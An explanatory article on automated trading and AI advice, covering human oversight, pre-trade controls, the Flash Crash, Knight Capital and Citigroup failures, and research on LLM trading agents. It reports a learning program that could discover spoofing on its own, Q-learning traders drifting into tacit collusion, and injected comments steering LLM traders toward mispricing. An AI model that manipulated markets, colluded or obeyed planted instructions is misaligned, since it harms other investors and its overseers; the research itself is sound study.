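# AI advice on strategy and automated trading: where machine recommendations should stop and human judgement begin

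## How does an automated trade differ from AI advice on strategy?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, choices that people would otherwise make themselves. The software may follow fixed rules written by a programmer or apply patterns learned from past data. In business, the term includes algorithmic trading, in which a program sets at least one parameter of an order to buy or sell, such as its price, size or timing. It also includes decision support, in which software informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Lenders use software both to score loan applications for an employee and to approve or refuse them outright.

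More recently, managers have begun to consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Managers sometimes ask them about strategic decisions, which are rare, costly and hard-to-reverse choices about an organisation's direction, such as whether to acquire a company or enter a market.

High-frequency trading, in which algorithms send and cancel very many orders within fractions of a second, differs most from that kind of advice. *Article 4 Definitions*, a page of the European Securities and Markets Authority's online rulebook, gives the legal definition, which has three elements. The firm uses infrastructure that cuts delay, such as by placing its computers next to the exchange's. The system starts, generates, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention. It also sends orders, quotes or cancellations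 at a high rate through the day.

### Three decisions

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security with its own money, at prices it sets. Suppose its program offers to buy a share at $99.98 and sell it at $100.02. The firm earns four cents whenever one customer sells it a share and another buys one from it. When the price moves on another exchange, the program has to cancel both orders and post new ones before a faster trader can trade at the old price. The program places a great many orders, each of which matters very little.

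For example, a woman applies online to borrow €8,000 for a used car. The lender's software collects her application and credit record, estimates a 6% chance that she will default, and compares that figure with a cut-off.

In the third decision, a manufacturer of industrial pumps is considering whether to buy its nearest competitor for €200 million, and its board will vote next month. The chief executive has given an LLM both companies' accounts and many market reports, and it recommended the purchase.

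The entries below are rough orders of magnitude and follow from how each business ordinarily works.

| | Market-making order | Consumer loan | Purchase of a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fractions of a second | Seconds by software, days with an employee's review | Weeks or months |
| Similar past cases | Millions of the firm's own orders | Thousands to millions of earlier loans | A handful, none very close |
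| When the result appears | Seconds to hours | Months to years | Years |
| Can anyone measure success? | Yes, as profit or loss | In part: repayment shows only for applicants who got a loan | Poorly: nobody sees the company that did not buy |
| Reversibility | The firm can cancel an open order, and can offset a completed trade at a cost | The lender can reconsider a refusal; it cannot easily recall money already lent | Very low once the two companies have merged plants and staff |
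| Whom an error harms | The firm first, then other traders if the error repeats at speed | The applicant, or the lender if she defaults | Owners and employees of both companies, suppliers, customers |

Speed is the most visible difference, but the number of past cases and the wait for a result probably matter more, because together they determine how quickly anyone can find out whether a method works. A little arithmetic gives the scale. Suppose a trading program makes money on 51% of its trades and the firm wants to tell this apart from coin-tossing. The share of wins in *n* independent trades varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*, so an edge of one percentage point is two standard deviations away from luck once *n* reaches 10,000. A busy program can get there in a day. (Real trades come in clusters and are not independent, so the firm needs more of them than the formula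 gives.)

Suppose an adviser on acquisitions is right 80% of the time, which would be an enormous edge for a trader. The same formula gives about 11 deals. A manufacturer that buys a company every five years would need more than half a century to make that many, and by then the adviser's early record would be mostly irrelevant.

The loan falls between the two. A lender with 100,000 past loans can check whether applicants given a 6% chance of default really default 6% of the time, but only among those it accepted. If the software wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the lender never sees the repayments that would have revealed the mistake. The mistake harms the borrower, who had no part in choosing the software.

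Felipe Csaszar, a professor of strategy at the University of Michigan, draws a different contrast. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports his remark that algorithmic trading was plainly feasible because "it was all about numbers. But strategy is all about words." This convincingly explains why programs were used in trading so much earlier than in strategy. A price feed is already in a form that a program can use, whereas the case for buying a competitor consists of contracts, interviews, rumours about a rival's plans and a view of where customers are going. LLMs work on words, so that obstacle has shrunk, and Csaszar thinks that what AI can do in strategy has changed. The obstacles in the table are different, because even if a model can read every document about the pump industry, the manufacturer still has only one decision,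 a result some years away and no second company to compare it with.

### Four stages of a decision

The trade and the acquisition are each a sequence of tasks, and software may do some of them and not others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

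The market maker's software does all four steps. It reads prices from several exchanges, estimates what the share is worth at that instant, picks the two prices to quote and sends the orders. People work outside this sequence, writing the program, setting limits on how much it may buy, and watching it run.

A loan application is automated as fully as a trade when the case is clear. The software fetches the credit record, computes the probability of default, approves or refuses the loan, and triggers the payment or the letter. For applicants near the cut-off, many lenders could have the software stop after the analysis and pass the file to an employee. Two people who apply on the same morning may therefore have their applications automated to different degrees without being able to tell.

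For the acquisition, the LLM has gathered some of the information, with the chief executive choosing the rest, and analysed it. By recommending the purchase, it has also taken part in the choice. The board still has to decide, and lawyers, bankers and managers carry out any purchase over many months.

More precise terms help to describe that overlap between analysis and choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, not an established scheme. In the loan example, "6% chance of default" is a prediction, "refuse" is a recommendation, refusing the loan is a decision, and sending the letter is its execution. Turning the prediction into a recommendation requires a cut-off, which somebody has to choose because no data can determine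 how much risk of default the lender is prepared to accept. An AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, can go from prediction to execution many times before anyone looks.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A trader who once set prices now supervises a program that sets them, which takes a different skill and is duller for most of the day. A loan officer who used to read every file may now see only the doubtful ones. A board that used to base its arguments on its managers' analysis may now argue about an LLM's analysis instead.

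### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if a person watches the system and can intervene but does not have to approve each decision. A European Commission expert group used both terms slightly more loosely in its 2019 ethics guidelines. According to *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, the group defined a human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". An organisation can meet that definition even if its staff approve nothing. According to the summary, a human in the loop is also often impossible, or not necessarily desirable.

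In automated trading, it can be impossible for a person to approve every order. A trader who needs two seconds to check an order can approve 1,800 in an hour, and a fast program can send that many in a second or so. By the time anyone had read an order, its price would be stale. The person can only be on the loop, supervising the program as it trades, so firms rely on automatic checks and limits instead of individual approval.

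For loans, the obstacle to human review is cost. An employee who spends ten minutes on each file can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so a lender with 5,000 applications a day would need more than a hundred reviewers. The lender could afford reviewers for large loans or borderline scores, but it would be under constant pressure to shorten the ten minutes. The acquisition already has a human in the loop, because a company cannot buy another until its directors agree. However, the directors may not examine the case themselves once they have a fluent recommendation.

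Such examination can go wrong through what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine, as when the loan officer refuses the applicant because of her score, although the payslips in the file show that the software misread her income. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The pump maker's directors might overlook a deficit in the competitor's pension fund because the LLM's summary left it out. Omissions are harder to guard against, since a sceptical reader has no statement to dispute.

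In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes systems that steer people's conclusions by filtering the options before people see them. It adds that people defer most readily when the data are complex or specialised and they feel unqualified to object.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. An experienced loan officer shows it when she overrules accurate scores because she trusts her impression of people, and her employer may well describe this as healthy human oversight. Both tendencies can occur in the same office, or in the same person on different days. Warning people against trusting the machine may therefore reduce one fault while making the other worse, and only by experiment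 can we learn which is larger in a given task.

### When the label misleads

"Decision support" and "human in the loop" describe how a process is meant to work. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect an automated decision. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It reasons that the system has already determined which data are relevant and what they imply before it makes a recommendation, so a person who merely agrees contributes nothing to the outcome.

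The paper's example is Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England. In 2017 it introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. This suggests deference but proves little by itself, because officers using their own judgement would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Distinguishing deference from judgement requires looking at cases where the tool was wrong and the officer had the means to notice.

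The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and supervise it accordingly. It does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, takes the same approach, and its first group of controls covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals. The measures it lists include the rate at which reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system. An organisation needs both figures, because a lender whose staff never override the software may have excellent software or inattentive staff, and nobody can tell which from the override rate alone.

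The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, sees the weak point in daily work, where the person a governance document puts in the loop may have little time to review decisions. A loan officer with forty seconds per file, for example, can approve loans but can't properly assess them.

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". A firm might try to escape the rules on algorithmic trading by arguing that a trader authorises every order before it is sent. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects that argument because a program still determined the price, quantity or timing, and in ESMA's view the risk to the market comes from those parameters. The briefing is non-binding guidance to national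 supervisors, but the binding rules support the same conclusion. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, which reproduces EU law that Britain retained, treats human intervention as limited or absent if software takes the decisions at even one step, whether that is starting an order, creating it, choosing where to send it or carrying it out.

According to ESMA, a tool that only informs a trader of an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. The same forecasting model can therefore be used in both kinds of trade. If it marks a share as underpriced and a trader then chooses the amount, price and timing, the trade is not algorithmic. If the model's signal feeds a program that sets the size of the order, the trade is algorithmic even if the trader clicks to confirm it. Software that forwards orders to an exchange falls outside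 the definition unless it also determines other parameters of the order.

ESMA's test applies fairly well, by analogy, to the pump manufacturer. If the LLM only supplied a market analysis and the directors chose the target, price and timing themselves, the model informed their decision. If the €200 million figure, the choice of competitor and the advice to bid before the summer all came from the model and the board approved them unchanged, then software set the parameters of the deal, and the board's vote resembles the trader's click.

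## How is automated trading controlled when no one can approve each order?

People control fast trading mostly before it starts. They choose the strategy, decide how much money it may put at risk, and test the program. They watch the program while it trades and can stop it. Much of their judgement goes into numerical limits they set in advance, such as the largest order a program may send, and software checks every order against these limits.

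### From the trading desk to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 300,000 shares trading at €20 each, worth €6 million in total. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the broker's program splits the full order, called the parent order, into 600 child orders of 500 shares and sends them out over the day. Each child order must first pass the firm's pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks made before an order reaches the market. ESMA lists five that EU firms must in principle apply to every instrument they trade by algorithm.

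A price collar rejects an order priced too far from a reference such as the last trade. With a collar of 5%, the program could not offer the fund's shares at €18. A maximum order value blocks the order when an employee types an extra zero and turns €6 million into €60 million. A maximum order volume limits the number of shares, which matters for very cheap stocks because a million shares at two cents cost only €20,000 and would pass most limits on value. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends in a given time, so it stops a program that posts and cancels the same harmless order thousands of times. A throttle on repeated execution halts a strategy that has run more often than the firm allowed for.

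The limits on value and volume do not help much if the firm applies them only to the child orders. A program stuck in a loop could send 6,000 orders of 500 shares when it should have sent 600 orders, and each one would look normal. ESMA expects firms to put limits on the parent order as well, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent order.

Some controls are hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and others are soft blocks, which warn traders but let them override the warning. ESMA does not consider a block hard if a trader or the trading desk can lift it, whatever the firm calls it. Traders must also not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Soft blocks trigger at lower thresholds, and ESMA recommends that overriding one should take some effort, such as typing in the order again.

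Firms choose the thresholds themselves. A €1 billion limit would catch almost nothing, while a €5 million limit would block our €6 million order although nothing is wrong with it. Traders usually have a reason to want higher limits, because a blocked order delays them and may lose them a client. ESMA wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits together, because they bring different expertise and responsibilities, and it expects firms to justify the figures with data.

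Once the orders are at the exchange, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not answer to that trader must watch them. Neither the head of the trading desk nor the IT department counts as independent, and in ESMA's view the IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. Those monitoring the orders can suspend one algorithm in one share or cancel orders more widely. As a last resort, they can use the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's open orders and stops its trading immediately. It cannot reverse completed trades, so if the program has already sold 200,000 of the fund's shares by mistake, the broker has to buy them back at whatever they then cost.

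The exchange has its own protection, a circuit breaker that pauses trading for everybody when a price moves too far or too fast. It works even if the firm hasn't noticed a problem, but it pauses trading whether the cause is a faulty program or bad news.

### What the rules require

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II sets out the general duties of firms that trade by algorithm, and a technical standard, RTS 6, adds the detail. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires the five pre-trade controls, and Article 16 requires the two lines of monitoring. Firms must also assess their own compliance every year, have senior management approve the result, and retest their algorithms after any material change. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

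Article 10 requires a firm to run stress tests showing that its systems could process twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A broker whose busiest day in that period brought 10 million messages would test with 20 million. The tests measure capacity, so a system can pass them even if the orders it processes are mistaken.

In its non-binding briefing of February 2026, ESMA interprets these duties as making hard blocks mandatory, and it strongly recommends soft blocks. It also says that a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without asking the vendor. Where one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for compliance. The law firm CMS finds it unclear how that would work in practice, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

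The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), brokers with direct access to an exchange need controls "reasonably designed" to prevent orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to prevent erroneous orders, which they should recognise by price, size or signs of duplication. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The EU text specifies particular mechanisms, whereas the US rule sets out what the controls must achieve and lets the broker design them. Both allow a program to trade without a person approving any of its orders.

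### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worry about Greece, when one large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The sale began at 2:32 p.m., according to a passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. Mother Jones identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed. The investor had instructed its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

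Under that instruction, selling can lead to more selling. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and if 50,000 change hands, it sells 4,500. High-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. The program responded by selling more. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the two staffs' lesson that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much.

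According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the findings, the investor had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and the E-Mini had fallen 5% within four and a half minutes. Individual shares were also affected. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000, according to the extracts on TraderPlanet. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 down.

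At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's circuit breaker stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could execute. Selling pressure then eased and prices steadied. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one episode isn't enough to prove it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day but might be too short after major news.

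The selling program followed its user's instructions. According to the official summary in MarketWatch's report, a customer with a large order has to choose how much human judgement goes into executing it. This customer chose a volume target with no price limit, though blaming everything on that choice would be too simple.

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) valued the 75,000 contracts at over $4 billion but saw no single culprit. FOW's figures support him, because investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and this seller accounted for less than half of them. An ordinary price collar might not have helped. If its reference price falls with the market, each sale can be close in price to the last one, however far the market drops.

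### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later the Market Access Rule was in force, and staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had concluded that the firm complied with it. In late July 2012, according to SEC findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied, the firm was copying new code onto the eight servers of its order router, the system that split parent orders into child orders. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the installation.

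The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and signalled Power Peg to stop, but had not tested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with that switch set, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth began sending child orders without stopping.

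Knight's router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

Its staff had been given a chance to prevent this.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, it lagged when trading was heavy, and it was not connected to the router, so it could not stop the orders.

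The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had people on the loop who noticed the trouble early, but they had no instructions about when to disconnect the router, and the SEC faulted the firm for that. Firms can make that decision much more easily in advance than during an incident whose cause nobody understands. An automatic stop could also have limited the damage. The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so a stop tied to the account's $2 million limit would have tripped within a second or two, without anyone having to find the bug.

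Knight had received a different kind of warning in October 2011, when a desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

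Citigroup's London business had both hard and soft blocks in place on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, when a trader set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. One unit cost about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

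The trader checked the total in a field that depended on an outside data feed, which was down. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, were set at $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock, and they removed 58 orders. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

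The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two British regulators later fined it about £62 million in total.

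The monitoring teams contributed almost nothing. One had handed its work to colleagues on another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave, and that desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders without escalating any. While the market fell, its staff rang other desks and searched the newswires to find out why. The other team's software filtered out nearly all of the suspension alerts, and the team didn't send its e-mail until 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had discovered the error at 09:07, after noticing that a risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one.

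The same person made the mistake, dismissed the warning and caught the error. Carelessness partly explains this, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator that supervises the largest banks and investment firms, suggests that habit and design mattered too. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up, and later indicated that traders frequently received it because of data problems. Internal auditors found in the same year that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. People who see a warning every day, usually for no good reason, learn to dismiss it. Retyping the order, as ESMA now recommends, might have exposed the wrong field, although a trader in a hurry could have repeated the mistake.

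Decisions other people had made years earlier mattered at least as much. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm added one in London only on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the mistaken order. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the order's value. Because of the pandemic, staff had also raised the price move that would suspend a stock from 5% to 15% in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident.

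A control can also disappear without anyone knowing. In May 2021 a software bug switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders, and the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one share. Citigroup's own monitors missed the problem because the disabled check produced no alerts, which is an error of omission. The exchange spotted it at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the program at 14:45, after it had generated more than a million orders.

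### Failures that never happened

Regulators wrote these accounts because something had gone badly wrong. When a hard block rejects a €60 million order that should have been €6 million, the trader corrects the figure and the public never hears of it. We therefore can't work out from three disasters how often the controls work, or what share of bad orders they stop. The accounts probably also make people look worse than they are, because they include the trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once but not the traders who read a warning and cancelled the order.

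The regulators' claims about what would have prevented each failure vary in strength. A $4 billion limit would necessarily have stopped a $444 billion basket. The SEC's view that a second technician could have caught the missed server at Knight is plausible but less certain, because the second technician could have missed it too.

There is little broader evidence on how well pre-trade controls work. ESMA and the national supervisors examined firms' controls in 2024, following up a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets that was almost certainly the Citigroup incident. They found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust. These findings do not show how many errors the controls prevent.

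ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control triggers. The count means little by itself, because 500 blocks in a month might mean 500 prevented errors or a limit so tight that it stops routine business. To tell which, a firm would have to follow up each blocked order and record whether it was a mistake. It could also send deliberately faulty orders through a test copy of the whole chain, from the trader's screen to the point where orders leave for the exchange. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had never tested the flow of an order across several of them.

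## What changes when AI agents choose the trading strategy?

The program behind the Flash Crash could not drop the selling target its customer had chosen or switch to buying. If the customer wanted another strategy, a person had to write or select one.

An AI agent can also choose the strategy. Suppose a fund manager gives an agent €10 million and tells it to earn as much as possible without losing more than 5%. The agent reads the news, concludes that airline shares are too expensive, bets against them, and reverses the bet two hours later when the oil price falls. The manager set only a goal and a limit. The fast automated system now decides what to trade and why, which might once have taken an investment committee a week.

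Pre-trade controls do not check that choice. An order to sell €50,000 of airline shares passes them whether the agent has found a real weakness in the industry or acted on a hoax. The firm's limits still cap its own losses. But if agents at 200 firms each sell €5 million in the same minute for the same reason, the market has to absorb €1 billion of sales even though every firm stays within its limits. Much of the research is therefore about whether AI traders act alike.

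### Who uses trading agents

Large trading firms have not gone this far, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). FMSB is a private body led by market participants, and it based the review on discussions with its members. The firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast a price that a conventional program then uses. FMSB found no fully autonomous market-facing AI, and was not aware of firms using generative AI, which includes LLMs, in direct trading.

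In FMSB's example of a currency dealer, LLMs turn news and central bank reports into a numerical signal. Several other models and a set of automatic limits come between that signal and the order, partly because LLMs are too slow to be used close to order placement.

FMSB also describes a more autonomous case, in which two bond dealers each deploy a program that learns from its own results how to quote prices. Such a program might learn, without anyone designing it to, that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders execute. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. FMSB wants every such agent to have one named person who owns the code and another who answers for its use.

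In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, agreed that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her source was the FMSB review, so this isn't independent confirmation. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) also judged fully autonomous trading by AI agents to be "not widespread" in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). Firms have little reason to describe their newest strategies to competitors or regulators, so some use may have gone unreported.

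Private customers may be moving faster. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Adoni (2026) reported for the trade publication Finance Magnates that brokers including Robinhood, IG and eToro now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Robinhood introduced the service in July 2026 and within a month had attracted at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users, or about 0.4%. Customers can limit how much money the agent can use and can disconnect it. The chief executive of ThinkMarkets, another broker, said that most people used its connection for analysis and research, although the trading volume it generated was growing.

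Nine of the ten major brokers and platforms in Adoni's count let customers connect Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Many customers could therefore depend on the same model, but the count doesn't measure how many have chosen it or given it similar instructions.

### Less herding than humans

In financial research, herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested LLMs for herding by repeating an experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

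In Hansen and Lee's experiment, eight traders take turns to buy, sell or wait. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier trades, and a computer adjusts the price after each one. The experiment used four LLMs, the most advanced of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the first version of the game, following one's own signal is always best. The LLMs did so fully in 61% of decisions, against 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the price adjusts slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The corresponding figures were 97% and 51%. The LLMs disregarded their signals in 0% to 9% of decisions, and the humans in about 20%. When the LLMs traded regardless of the signal, they went against the crowd.

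Some of this independence was a mistake. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52, and an LLM with a bad signal bought because it calculated an expected value of 30 from the signal's 70% accuracy alone. The low price already reflected other traders' bad signals. Combining the price and the signal by Bayes's rule gives an expected value of about 7, so the LLM should have sold.

Hansen and Lee then told the LLMs when herding was the most profitable choice, to imitate the tuning that financial firms would probably do. In the second version of the game, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions. LLMs in products that firms have optimised for profit may therefore herd, despite the lack of herding in the original test.

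The LLMs were also sensitive to labels that should not matter. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. The newer Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected.

### The same news, the same reaction

Traders can also act alike without copying anyone, because they respond to the same news in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested this with three newer LLMs and four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One hoax, a fake press release about Emulex, wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's market value within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold their whole position in every decision they made on it.

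The models split on the other hoaxes. DeepSeek's and Google's models nearly always sold on a 2013 tweet from the hacked account of the Associated Press and on a false report about the Pentagon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the same items, and in nearly all of those it noted that the item needed confirmation. Some of the apparent caution came only from remembering the original hoax. Google's model sold in 28% of decisions when the tweet kept its original wording, and often named the 2013 hack when it didn't sell. It sold in 96% once the researchers had changed a single name.

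Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similar LLMs' trading decisions are and examined why that matters in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each order that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

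If these leftover parts are independent, one trader's excess buying tends to cancel another's excess selling. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across *N* traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single trader. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of almost one half. With 100 independent traders the variance would fall to about 0.0002. With that correlation it stays near 0.010, almost 50 times as high.

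The correlation was higher for pairs of models that scored better on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, so spreading customers across several AI providers might not help much.

That finding needs some caution because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with the others. Finally, good traders will sometimes agree because they are right, and the leftover part includes reactions to price trends and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible.

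The team's simulated market shows both possibilities. Some traders were LLMs and others bought and sold at random. The true value of the market's one asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more LLMs took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every round, all saying that the value shown to the LLMs was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. When only LLMs traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone.

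Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in that market, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% and 68% for the other two. This fits the paper's title, but three models with three runs each are too few to show that more capable models make a market riskier. The comments also included a direct instruction, so the experiment partly measured whether the models followed instructions in the prompt.

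LLMs can also disagree too much. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, used LLMs to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at low prices, which hurts those who stay, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. The LLMs all withdrew from very weak funds and all stayed in very strong ones. For funds in between, LLMs with identical instructions made different guesses, and only some withdrew. They became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund.

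These results are compatible. LLMs seem to behave alike when a headline or signal points clearly in one direction, and less alike when the right choice depends on what others will do. A market panic can involve both a clear signal and a choice that depends on other traders.

### Learning not to compete

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older method in which a program scores each possible action, adjusts the scores after each result and increasingly picks the highest-scoring action. These programs coordinated well, but when the fund could default, they too often withdrew when staying was the better choice.

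Suppose withdrawing always returns €95, while staying returns €110 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of €99. After one total loss, the program's score for staying may drop below 95. The program then withdraws every time and never gets the results that would correct the score. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, because people tend to avoid anything that has burned them once.

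A similar bias can make learning programs stop competing with one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders who knew an asset's true value. A simpler example shows what they stand to gain. Programs A and B both know that a share trading at €100 is worth €112. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price. Their profits are:

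| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 | A €18,000, B €18,000 | A €15,000, B €20,000 |
| A buys 4,000 | A €20,000, B €15,000 | A €16,000, B €16,000 |

In a single round, each program earns more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does. Yet both earn more if they each buy 3,000 than if they each buy 4,000. The investors who sell to them then receive €106 instead of €108, and the price ends further from the true value.

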